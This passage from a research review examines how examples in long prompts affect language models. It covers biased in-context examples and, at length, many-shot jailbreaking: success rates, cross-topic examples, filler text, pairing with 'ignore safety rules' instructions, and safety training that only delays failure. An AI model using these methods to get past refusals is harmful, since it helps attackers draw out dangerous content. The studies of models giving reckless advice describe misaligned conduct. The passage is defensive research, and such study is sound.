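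The auditor has to be capable enough to notice subtle bias. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B as the auditor, bias rose by 6.25 points under Mem0, more than with no audit. A fixed instruction to ignore biased history helped less than the DeepSeek auditor did, partly because the assistants began to favour marginalized groups, which the measure also counts as bias.

Ma and colleagues also report that tagging reduced the spread of bias between domains by an average of 40.6%. It succeeded in 72.6% of the cases they compared.

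Tagging doesn't require group labels, and a developer could use the same auditor on the examples in a long prompt. The auditor would find prejudiced remarks but would probably miss unequal base rates, because they can't be seen in any single example.

### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this reduces implicit bias, meaning associations that appear in indirect tasks even when a model avoids openly biased statements. In one task, a model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and pairs each with a man's or a woman's name. The score is

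share of career words paired with men + share of family words paired with women − 1.

The bias score is 0 if the model shows no association and 1 if it follows the stereotype every time. Apsel and Jones ran 50 trials for each of 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
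| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain all of the difference. The Claude comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning because Apsel and Jones used the same model with reasoning off and on. Turning on reasoning had no significant effect on Gemini. Llama has no reasoning setting, and asking it to think step by step had no effect.

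Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause", which is neutral but often appears near words like "damage", and found no similar reduction. In the social test, the link between race and guilt weakened most, while associations with skin tone and weight hardly changed. The models that improved may have recognized and avoided a familiar stereotype. If so, reasoning would do less to counter an unfamiliar pattern in one company's records.

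Other results are mixed. Sivakumar and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3 8B's bias score from 27.8% to 34.4%, although their text describes the change as an improvement. When Qiu and colleagues combined step-by-step reasoning with an instruction to avoid bias, the WinoBias gap shrank in all six models they tested. None of these experiments put a long series of examples before the question.

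### Testing a prompt before using it

Because a remedy can help one model and harm another, a developer has to test the actual prompt on the actual model. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations*, point out that earlier studies often relied on only a few prompts, and they examine how results change with the instruction, the examples and the debiasing text. A basic check could go as follows:

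1. Set aside test cases from each group with answers the developer trusts, and keep them out of the prompt. Copies of one case that differ only in the person's group are also useful.
2. Run the cases with no examples, then with, say, 10, 50 and 200. At each length, try several random sets of examples and several random orders of each set.
3. For each group, record how often the model gives a positive answer, misses a true positive and raises a false alarm. Count refusals and "unknown" answers separately, and note which group each gap favours.
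4. Compare the average and the worst gap at each length with the zero-shot gap. Then repeat the test with the remedy in place.

The test set has to be large enough to distinguish bias from chance, because even an unbiased model will usually show some gap between groups. If it answers positively about half the time and each group has 100 independent cases, the gap will be within 14 points in 95% of tests. Reducing that margin to 5 points takes about 800 cases per group. Matched copies usually require fewer, because the other differences between applicants cancel out. Testing more example orders shows how much the order matters, but it can't make up for too few test cases.

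## How many harmful examples override refusals

Claude 2.0, a model Anthropic released in 2023, refused almost every harmful request when the prompt contained eight or fewer examples of an assistant complying. With 205 examples, it answered between 39% and 73% of the requests, depending on the topic. These results come from the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues that introduced many-shot jailbreaking. AI companies have since replaced all five models in the study, and there seems to be no public many-shot success rate for any current frontier model.

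### Three tests and five models

The study used three tests. The first used requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. A model wrote about 2,500 questions for each category, and the researchers checked 200 from each by hand. The second test asked yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, and counted the answers that fit the trait. The third used 568 harmless questions. Its examples showed an assistant insulting the user, and the researchers counted how often the model did the same.

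Each prompt contained an invented conversation followed by the test question. Chat products such as ChatGPT did not let users insert invented assistant replies, so the basic method worked only through developer APIs.

Claude 2.0 also classified each reply to the misuse requests as a refusal or as potentially harmful. It matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies. The researchers recorded the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers too (lower means more likely).

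The personality test covered Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. It excluded Google's models because Google offered no access to the probabilities. The misuse and insult results are for Claude 2.0 only.

### Results with up to 256 examples

The table shows the attack success rate on misuse requests. The researchers used the same final questions at every prompt length, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise in the rate.

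| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All of these percentages are multiples of 1/256, which implies 256 questions per category. The classifier made mistakes on about 2% of replies, or roughly five in 256, so the few apparent successes with eight or fewer examples may be classifier errors. The paper gives no error bars, but with 256 questions, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

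Anil and colleagues write that the attack did not work at all with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. "Consistently" seems too strong for the misuse requests, since Claude 2.0 still refused about 60% of the violent or hateful ones with 205 examples. They also report that the attack's success rate did not plateau in prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. This is clear for three of the categories, but the rate for discrimination rose by only three percentage points between 128 and 205 examples. That rise could be chance, so the rate may have been levelling off.

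The other two tests needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality test, about 128 examples were enough for all five models to give the malevolent answer nearly every time, although Llama 2's small context window limited how many it could take. These tests were probably easier to fail, because the personality questions need only a one-word answer and the questions in the insult test contain nothing recognizably dangerous. The results therefore don't show that 128 examples would get weapons instructions out of GPT-4.

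A current million-token window could hold nearly 3,000 examples like those in the misuse test, at about 340 tokens each. That is more than ten times as many as the team tried, and we can't tell from the published curves what would happen with that many.

### A trend before any refusal fails

Claude 2.0 refused all 256 violent or hateful requests when given 1, 2, 4 or 16 examples. A tester who counted only successful attacks would have concluded that the examples had no effect.

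The negative log-likelihoods fell steadily in all four categories from the first few examples onwards, so even those examples made a difference. The decline followed the power law described earlier, with similar slopes across the categories. Claude therefore probably refused violent requests more firmly because it was less likely to comply with them at the start, and the examples seem to have affected its responses to those requests about as fast as its responses to the others.

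Measuring probabilities also takes less work than counting successes. A model processes text from left to right, so one pass through a prompt with 100 examples gives the probability of each of the 100 answers, given the examples before it. To count successes, a tester has to generate and judge a full reply to each question at each prompt length.

A developer can see from a falling curve that a model with a perfect score on short prompts may be getting closer to failure as its prompts get longer, but can't predict from the curve when the first refusal will fail.

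### Examples on a different topic from the request

If many-shot jailbreaking worked only when the examples matched the request, it would mostly return dangerous information the user already had. Anil and colleagues therefore tested whether examples on some topics would make a model answer harmful requests on others.

When the target requests involved deception, examples from the discrimination category alone did not make Claude 2.0 answer them, but examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

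One interpretation is that the model infers from varied examples that the assistant in the conversation will comply with requests in general. In the Bayesian account, the examples are evidence about what kind of assistant the conversation shows. A long run of answers about discrimination fits an assistant that answers only discriminatory requests at least as well as it fits one that answers anything, so adding more of these answers does not favour the general assistant over the narrow one.

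Suppose instead that the prompt also includes answers about violence and illegal goods. If the narrow assistant would answer such a request 1% of the time and the general one 90% of the time, each of these examples multiplies the odds favoring the general assistant over the narrow one by 90. Real models need far more examples than this implies, because they extract only part of the information in each one. The examples would also fit an assistant that answers everything except deception requests, but that rule is so odd that its prior is presumably very low.

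The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than the contrast suggests, because the paper shows narrow examples failing for only one pair of topics. When the researchers left out the target topic in each of the four categories in turn, success still rose with the number of examples. But in most categories it was lower than with matching examples, so the topic mattered even when the examples were varied.

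Similarity between topics could also explain part of the result. The study's definition of deception includes fraudulent schemes, which have more in common with illegal goods than with discrimination. The form of the answers may also matter, since answering the paper's sample question about discrimination means writing an argument, while answering the one about deception means writing a plan. A varied set of examples is more likely to include one close to the target question in both topic and form, and the model could use that example without inferring anything about the assistant's general character. Later experiments also gave conflicting results on how much the topic and content of the examples matter.

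The format of the conversation mattered less. Changing how the prompt marked the two speakers shifted the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope.

### Larger models learn faster from the examples

Anil and colleagues found that larger models had larger exponents across five sizes of model in the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning.

A difference in exponents can greatly change the number of examples needed. In a hypothetical case where the negative log-likelihood starts at 4 and has to fall to 1, a model with an exponent of 0.25 needs 256 examples and a model with an exponent of 0.5 needs 16.

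The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at in-context learning generally, since the harmful examples rely on the same ability. If they are right, a developer who makes a model better at learning from long prompts also makes it easier to jailbreak with them, unless safety training improves at the same time. But the relationship with size isn't simple. The formula that gave every size in an older model family the same exponent fit two harmless datasets but not the psychopathy questions.

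Newer models are not necessarily easier to jailbreak, even though they are usually larger or more capable than the ones they replace. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, and found that success generally fell with newer releases. Some small models also resisted better than large ones, apparently because they could not follow complicated instructions and gave replies that were useless to an attacker. A large model may therefore be more susceptible than a smaller model of the same generation, but less susceptible than a small model from two years earlier.

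### An internal replication on HarmBench

A separate part of the Anthropic team repeated the experiment with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The 200 requests covered areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. With 128 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The best earlier method HarmBench had tested on the model reached 2%, and asking directly never worked.

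The 31% is lower than the original misuse test's average of about 46% with the same number of examples. It may understate the effect in some areas, because the kinds of request with the lowest success rates also had the fewest examples in the prompts. Examples from the same category as the request raised success somewhat, especially in shorter prompts. Combining many-shot prompts with other jailbreak methods can also reduce the number of examples needed.

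GPT-4 judged the many-shot replies, whereas the 2% comes from HarmBench's published results. In the team's comparison of 200,000 replies, GPT-4's judgements matched HarmBench's labels 91% of the time. In 77% of the disagreements, HarmBench had labelled the reply harmful and GPT-4 had not. Because GPT-4 labelled fewer replies harmful overall, a difference in judging is unlikely to explain the gap between 31% and 2%. The replication makes a coding error in the original experiments less plausible, but it comes from the same company and covers only one model.

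Judges can differ far more than this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of attack on three open models. For attacks that use languages with little training data, the average success rate was 96.0% when they judged replies by matching keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them using standard scoring instructions. The number of attempts also mattered. When they drew 100 replies to each request without changing it, the success rate was 100% by keywords and 50% by the language model.

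Both findings affect how to read the figures for Claude 2.0. The refusal classifier checked whether a reply was potentially harmful, not whether its information was correct and usable, so a stricter judge would probably have found fewer successes. But the rates appear to come from a single reply to each question, and a user who can try again has more chances to succeed. Comparing the 73% for deception with a figure from another study would mean little without knowing how that study judged replies and how many attempts it allowed.

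### Broad misalignment from narrow examples

The misuse test measured whether harmful examples lead a model to answer harmful requests, but such examples might also affect its answers to ordinary questions. Researchers first saw this kind of spread after fine-tuning and called it emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the original case, in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

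Nikita Afonin and colleagues later reported a similar effect from examples in a prompt, without any change to the model's weights. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what causes it. They collected reckless advice about money and extreme sports and put eight pieces of it in each prompt. The same text appeared either as an assistant's answers to earlier questions or as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects such as philosophy or personal wishes.

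Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each reply from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To exclude nonsense, a reply counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Human raters who did not know which version they were reading largely agreed with these judgements and found slightly more misaligned replies than Claude did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies about 30 percentage points more often when it received the advice as an assistant's answers than when it received the same advice as documents. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples for each subject and was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. For instance, when asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model advised cutting off existing sources of support to force a quicker adjustment.

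Misaligned replies therefore required both harmful text and a prompt that presented it as behaviour to continue. Safe advice presented in the same way led to no misaligned replies. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary instruction-following could explain this pattern, so the results don't show that the model took on a new character.

In these results, examples about money changed answers about loneliness, even though discrimination examples had failed to unlock deception requests. One difference is that Liu and colleagues' test questions were mostly harmless, so the model usually had no refusal to overcome. Reckless advice about an ordinary problem may be much easier to elicit than instructions for a scam. The models also came from different companies and were more than two years apart.

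For the financial advice, Gemini's misalignment was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. This is the opposite of the pattern in many-shot jailbreaking. The model may detect the problem more easily when it sees a longer series of reckless answers. Developers can't assume that the longest prompt is always the most dangerous.

The effect also varied widely between models. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, with gaps of 11 points for financial advice and 12.5 for a set of false beliefs. Liu and colleagues found no effect in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples; they mostly refused or became incoherent.

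Grok's replies also depended on where the text seemed to come from. In one experiment, the prompt explicitly asked the model to continue in the same way. Grok then gave misaligned replies 35% of the time when financial advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier answers, and less than 2% of the time when it appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini's replies showed no such difference. Without the explicit request, both models gave misaligned replies less than 5% of the time, regardless of the apparent source. A few bad answers in a log of past conversations may therefore do little harm unless something else in the prompt asks the model to continue in the same way.

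### Current models

Anil and colleagues briefed other AI developers before publishing in April 2024, and Anthropic had added some protections by then. Companies have had more than two years to respond, but their publications since then mostly concern jailbreaks in general.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions, but gives no figure for many-shot prompts. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, from the generation just before its current models, gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In conversations with several turns, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Such tests may include long conversations, but they are weak evidence of how a model responds to a prompt with hundreds of harmful examples.

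Outside testers have found large differences between companies' models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as methods that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a model with no universal jailbreaks could still fail often. Many-shot prompts made Claude 2.0 answer 73% of deception requests, which is below the 75% threshold.

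Some researchers still test many-shot prompts directly, usually on older or smaller models. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the two small models, a harmful request's activations had moved fully into the region typical of harmless requests after 16 examples. Claude 2.0 complied with at most 6% of misuse requests after 16 examples. The small models may be easier to jailbreak, or activations may shift well before a model starts to comply. Researchers can't make the same comparison for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra because they have no access to those models' activations.

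## Whether the examples or the prompt's length cause the failure

Every harmful example added to a prompt also makes the prompt longer. Claude 2.0 may have stopped refusing because it learned from the examples to comply, or because its refusals weaken in long prompts whatever they contain. The difference matters for defence because a filter for harmful examples would miss a long prompt full of harmless text. The evidence suggests both effects exist, in different models and at different lengths. In most recent models, length alone does little to weaken refusals of openly harmful requests.

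### The same length with more or fewer examples

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts with up to 128,000 tokens of different kinds of text and then made a harmful request. Their main tests covered six open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used 50 clearly harmful requests, ran each test with five random orders of the examples, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. With only 50 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which reshuffling the examples does not reduce.

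Most of the tests also began with an instruction to ignore safety rules, which itself pushed the models towards compliance.

Three sets of harmful examples were used to compare the effect of prompt length with that of the number of examples. Each set filled 128,000 tokens, with 128 long examples in the first, 512 medium ones in the second, and 2,048 short ones in the third. The table gives the attack success rate for the two models that failed most often at full length.

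| Tokens per example | Llama 3.1 70B, full length | Qwen 2.5 7B, full length | Llama 3.1 70B, 128 examples | Qwen 2.5 7B, 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 88% | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| About 250 | 85% | 87% | 4% | 4% |
| About 60 | 80% | 64% | 68% | 2% |

At full length, both models usually complied, whether the prompt held 128 examples or 2,048. With 128 examples, the attack's success depended mostly on how long the examples were. Kim and colleagues conclude that prompt length matters more than the number of examples. The 68% for Llama is an exception, since that prompt had only about 8,000 tokens.

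This comparison can't rule out learning from the examples, because longer examples also contain more harmful text to learn from. At full length, all three sets contained about the same amount of harmful text. The other four models complied with at most 14% of requests at full length, so the jump in success near 128,000 tokens is not a general property of long prompts.

### Harmless and meaningless text

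A better test keeps the length fixed and changes the content. Kim and colleagues replaced the harmful examples with ordinary questions and answers, essays, and meaningless placeholder text. The table shows success rates at full length for the three models with the largest effects, using prompts that included the instruction to ignore safety rules. The other three models stayed at or below 13% with every kind of text listed.

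| Text in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 85% | 87% | 14% |
| Half harmful, half harmless examples | 68% | 50% | 1% |
| Harmless examples | 33% | 71% | 4% |
| Meaningless questions and answers | 76% | 10% | 12% |
| Meaningless continuous text | 95% | 18% | 27% |
| Essays | 15% | 68% | 16% |

Llama 3.1 70B complied with 95% of the requests after meaningless text, so it didn't need to see examples of harmful compliance first. Length can't be the only factor either, because the figures in Llama's column range from 15% to 95%. The two most affected models also responded to different texts. Meaningless prose had a large effect on Llama and a small one on Qwen 2.5 7B, while essays did the reverse.

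Results from Gemini 1.5 Pro are more evidence that the prompt's length alone doesn't cause the failure. With its safety filters off, the model complied with about 14% of requests without examples, 31% after 512 varied harmful examples, and only 3% after one harmless example repeated 512 times.

Kim and colleagues report that the topic of the examples had no consistent effect, and that varied examples were not reliably more effective than examples on a single topic. But the differences between topics were sometimes large. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 43% of requests after examples of discrimination and with all of them after examples about crime. Discrimination was also the least effective of the six topics for Qwen 2.5 14B.

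### Failures in short prompts

Some of the largest effects appeared in short prompts. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 3% of requests when the prompt contained the instruction to ignore safety rules but no examples. Adding one harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens, raised compliance to 83%, while adding one harmful example instead raised it to 47%. Compliance then fell as the prompt grew, to almost zero with 128 to 256 harmless examples, before rising again at full length.

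Essays produced a similar rise and fall. The attack success rate against Llama was 3% with about 500 tokens of essays, 91% with 8,000 and 15% with 128,000. If refusals weakened steadily as prompts got longer, the success rate would not have fallen.

Kim and colleagues suggest that question-and-answer examples teach a model to respond to whatever it is asked. If so, harmless examples would also teach compliance, since the assistant in them answers every question. Learning from the examples could then explain failures after harmless examples, but not after essays, which contain no requests for an assistant to answer.

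The instruction to ignore safety rules makes these results hard to interpret. When the researchers used an ordinary instruction to be helpful instead, harmful examples had almost no effect in short prompts. Success rates still jumped at full length, to 78% for Llama 3.1 70B and 92% for Qwen 2.5 7B. So the jump didn't depend on the instruction to ignore safety rules, but the failures in short prompts probably did. The researchers tested the ordinary instruction only with harmful examples, so their results can't show whether harmless text would also have weakened refusals under that instruction.

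The full-length results may also reflect a general loss of reliability. The prompts nearly filled the models' 128,000-token context windows, and models often become unreliable near that limit, even on harmless tasks. The study did not measure performance on harmless tasks at the same lengths. GPT-4o was told to judge mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused reply that did not refuse could count as a successful attack.

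### Before and after instruction tuning

Kim and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which here included safety training. The untuned model gave harmful answers mainly after harmful examples, as the learning explanation predicts. The tuned model resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones.

The increase was modest. When told to ignore safety rules, the tuned model complied with 14% to 22% of requests after one to eight harmless examples, and with at most 2% after 128 or more. It complied with no requests after four or more harmful examples.

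One plausible reason is that tuning taught the model to treat a series of harmful answers as a warning sign. Meta reported that it had fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, and a harmless series would not trigger a defence of that kind. The untuned model had no safety training, so its good record after harmless examples may reflect continuing the text in some other way rather than refusing. The comparison covers only one small model.

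### Why the results differ from the 2024 study

Claude 2.0 complied more often as Anil and colleagues added harmful examples, but in the newer study Llama 3.1 8B stopped complying after a few examples. The studies differed in several ways besides the model.

Anil and colleagues generated their examples with a model that had not been trained to avoid harm. Kim and colleagues, who took theirs mostly from public datasets, suggest that many-shot jailbreaking may work better with harmful content the target model has not seen before. Nobody has tested this by giving the same model both sets of examples.

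The choice of measure also explains part of the disagreement. Anil and colleagues relied heavily on the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers. Kim and colleagues found that this measure fell steadily for Llama 3.1 8B, meaning that harmful answers became more likely, while the success rate of attacks stayed near zero, so both studies could be right about the same model. Kim and colleagues also object that the measure tends to fall as prompts get longer, so a falling curve may not be specific to harmful behaviour. The measure can't explain all of the disagreement, though, because Anil and colleagues also measured success rates, and those rose on Claude 2.0.

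Differences between the models can't explain all of it either. Chen and colleagues reported a success rate of 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B on the HarmBench requests, although their paper gives the number of examples as 32 in one place and 64 in another. They used different requests from Kim and colleagues and a different judge, Llama Guard 3. Kim and colleagues had kept only requests that models refused when asked directly, which probably lowered their success rates.

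The shift in activations that Chen and colleagues observed doesn't settle the matter either, because their main experiment had no matching series of harmless examples to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of the longer prompt.

The 2024 study partly controls for length, because varied examples got the model to comply with requests about deception when the same number of examples about discrimination did not. Length can't explain the difference unless the varied examples were much longer. Liu and colleagues also compared reckless advice presented as an assistant's answers with reckless advice presented as documents. Their results show that, in short prompts, presentation can matter even when the amount of text hardly changes.

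### Length alone in newer models

Newer studies have tested long contexts without a series of harmful examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 openly stated harmful requests. The average share of safe responses was 100% without added context, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000.

Much of the drop came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, whose share fell to 55%. Without it, the average at 64,000 tokens would have been about 97%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. These figures apply only to openly stated requests. Fu and colleagues found models much less reliable when they had to infer the harmful aim.

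Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, including random tokens, fiction and encyclopedia articles. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed very high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but the main text describes a fall by half.

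A lower refusal rate did not necessarily make an agent more dangerous. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero with 200,000 tokens of padding, so it had also lost the ability to do useful work. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, from 80% to 40%, while its refusals increased. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. If a study reports only refusals, readers could mistake this general decline for a change in safety.

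### What each explanation can account for

Learning from the examples best explains the results on Claude 2.0. Compliance rose well before the prompts reached 128,000 tokens, the type of example mattered, and harmless tasks showed the same kind of learning curve. This explanation also fits the Bayesian account, but it can't explain the effects of essays and meaningless prose.

If models lose safety behaviour as prompts get longer, that could explain why Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B failed near the end of their context windows with very different numbers of examples. But it can't explain why the effect depended so much on the content, why Llama 3.1 70B failed after one short example, or why most recent models still refused at 64,000 tokens.

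The examples and the prompt's length can both contribute to the failure. Harmful examples could make compliance more likely at any length, while a nearly full context window makes some models less reliable at everything, including refusing. To separate the effects, researchers would need to test the same models at the same lengths with harmful examples, harmless examples and ordinary prose, all with a neutral instruction. They would also need to measure performance on harmless tasks as well as refusals.

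### Controls for studies of bias

The same problem affects research on bias. A study that compares 200 biased examples with no examples changes both the content and the length of the prompt. A better estimate of the effect of the biased content is

*D*(*k*) − *D*ₙ(*k*),

where *D*(*k*) is the disparity with *k* biased examples and *D*ₙ(*k*) is the disparity with the same amount of neutral text. Suppose the disparity is 6 points without examples, 10 points with the biased examples and 9 points with neutral text of equal length. The comparison with no examples would blame the biased content for 4 points, but it added only one.

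Few of the bias experiments have such a control:

- Sivakumar and colleagues compared equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical examples, so length can't explain much of the gap between them. It could explain the small rise over the prompt without examples, because even their "neutral" set consisted of gendered sentences. Their short irrelevant statements were a control only for one-line debiasing instructions.
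- *BiasICL* kept the number of examples fixed while changing the base rates for each group, so length can't explain the gaps that followed. When the researchers added balanced examples, however, the prompt grew too, and GPT-4o's new gap on skin images could have come from either change.
- Ma and colleagues included conversations with the same number of turns but no biased remarks. This is the closest to a neutral control of equal length, although it concerns stored memories.
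- Hida and colleagues compared scripted conversations containing stereotyped misinformation with single questions. A neutral conversation of the same length would have shown how much of the increase in biased replies came from the misinformation, though a few extra turns are unlikely to explain such a large one.

The neutral text should also have the same format as the biased examples, since Llama and Qwen responded differently to questions and answers than to continuous prose. For a prompt of past loan decisions, a suitable control would be an equally long series of unrelated classification examples that mention no people. Researchers should repeat the comparison at several lengths, because an effect may appear at 128,000 tokens but not at 8,000, or the reverse.

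## What further safety training changes

Safety training can weaken many-shot jailbreaking by making harmful answers less likely at the start, so that an attacker needs more examples, or by reducing the effect of each added example. In 2024, every kind of training that Anil and colleagues tried on Claude models made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce the effect of each added example. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did reduce that effect in a small open model, but they tested it only on prompts with no more examples than its training data contained.

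### Higher intercept or lower exponent

In the power law *C n*^(−α) + *K*, a higher intercept *C* means that harmful answers start out less likely, and a lower exponent α means that added examples have less effect. The table uses the earlier invented case, with *C* = 4, α = 0.5 and *K* = 0, and gives the probability of one particular harmful answer before and after two kinds of training, one that doubles *C* and one that cuts α to 0.05.

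| Harmful examples | Before training | Higher intercept | Lower exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 3% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 4% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 5% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 6% |

With one example in the prompt, the model with the higher intercept looks more than 50 times safer than the model with the lower exponent. With 256 examples, the higher-intercept model gives the harmful answer 61% of the time, while the lower-exponent model gives it 5% of the time. Raising the intercept only means that the prompt needs four times as many examples to make the model fail.

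Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a delay may be enough for a model with a short context window. But a short window makes the model less useful, and attackers can combine many-shot prompts with other jailbreaks that lower the intercept again. They therefore argue that a lasting defence has to lower the exponent or raise *K*, the level at which the curve flattens.

### Training Claude to resist the attack

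Anil and colleagues first followed the curves through ordinary safety training. They measured insults at several points during supervised fine-tuning, and both insults and deceptive answers during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall. (One caption in the paper says that the intercept decreased, but the plots and the main text show it rising.)

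Reinforcement learning can also make a model more confident in its top answers, which would make all other answers look less likely even if its preferences had not changed. To check for this, the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers. Even the best temperature undid only a small part of the rise.

The researchers then trained a model specifically against the attack. They wrote prompts with one to ten examples and varied whether the example questions, the example answers and the final question were harmful. In all eight combinations, the correct final reply was harmless. After supervised fine-tuning on up to about a billion tokens, they tested the model with up to 30 examples. Harmful answers were now less likely with few examples, but adding examples still made them more likely at about the same rate as before.

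Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through this stage and replaced the usual harmful requests in its training with many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. The model received a low score whenever an attack got it to produce a harmful reply. The intercept rose, but the exponent did not change, and *K* did not change noticeably. Varying the share of attacks in the training, up to half, made no qualitative difference.

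Before the supervised training, adding harmless examples to the prompt made harmless answers more likely. Afterwards, adding them made almost no difference, probably because the model had already learned what harmless answers look like. Harmful examples still affected it as strongly as before, so it had not lost the general ability to learn from its prompt, which would have been a serious problem for anyone who uses long prompts for ordinary work.

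Anil and colleagues concluded that none of these methods gave long-term protection. They left open whether a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning might work, but expected it would be hard to do without damaging something else.

### A lower prior with the same ability to learn

In the Bayesian account, a higher intercept corresponds to a lower prior for the harmful task. Arora and colleagues tested whether training changes anything else, starting with their small models of five random processes. They fine-tuned these models on only one process, then tried to bring back the other four with examples in the prompt.

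Modest fine-tuning greatly reduced the priors of the other four processes but left the models' knowledge of them mostly intact, so examples in the prompt could still bring those processes back. More fine-tuning damaged that knowledge too.

The prior shifted abruptly to the favoured process once fine-tuning passed a threshold. This threshold was higher for larger models, so the same amount of fine-tuning could make a small model almost stop using the other processes while a larger model would still readily switch back to them.

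Arora and colleagues gave every model the same amount of computing power, so the larger models had also made fewer passes through the pre-training data. The biggest fine-tuning set was as large as the whole of pre-training for the largest model, but less than a fifth as large for the smallest model that could learn from examples. The larger models' priors therefore moved more slowly even though they received more fine-tuning relative to their pre-training. If this held for commercial models, developers would have to increase safety training as their models grow, but the largest model here had only 114 million parameters.

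A repeat of the experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. DPO made the models worse at every process, including the favoured one. All four scaling laws being compared fitted the results less well as training continued, so the fitted priors are harder to interpret in this case.

Finally, Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before instruction tuning (Base) and after it (Instruct). Instruct had lower priors for answering harmful requests and for three undesirable personality traits. But as the number of examples grew, the estimated weight of the unwanted behaviour approached its maximum in both versions. The researchers suggest that companies may use too little computing power for this later training, compared with pre-training, to change more than the prior.

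This conclusion comes from one pair of models and depends on a law that fitted real models no better than the alternatives. It also concerns the probability of particular answers, which can rise while a model keeps refusing, as Kim and colleagues found with the same Instruct model.

### A flatter curve in Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to improve the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B with two defences. Panickssery had also worked on the 2024 study.

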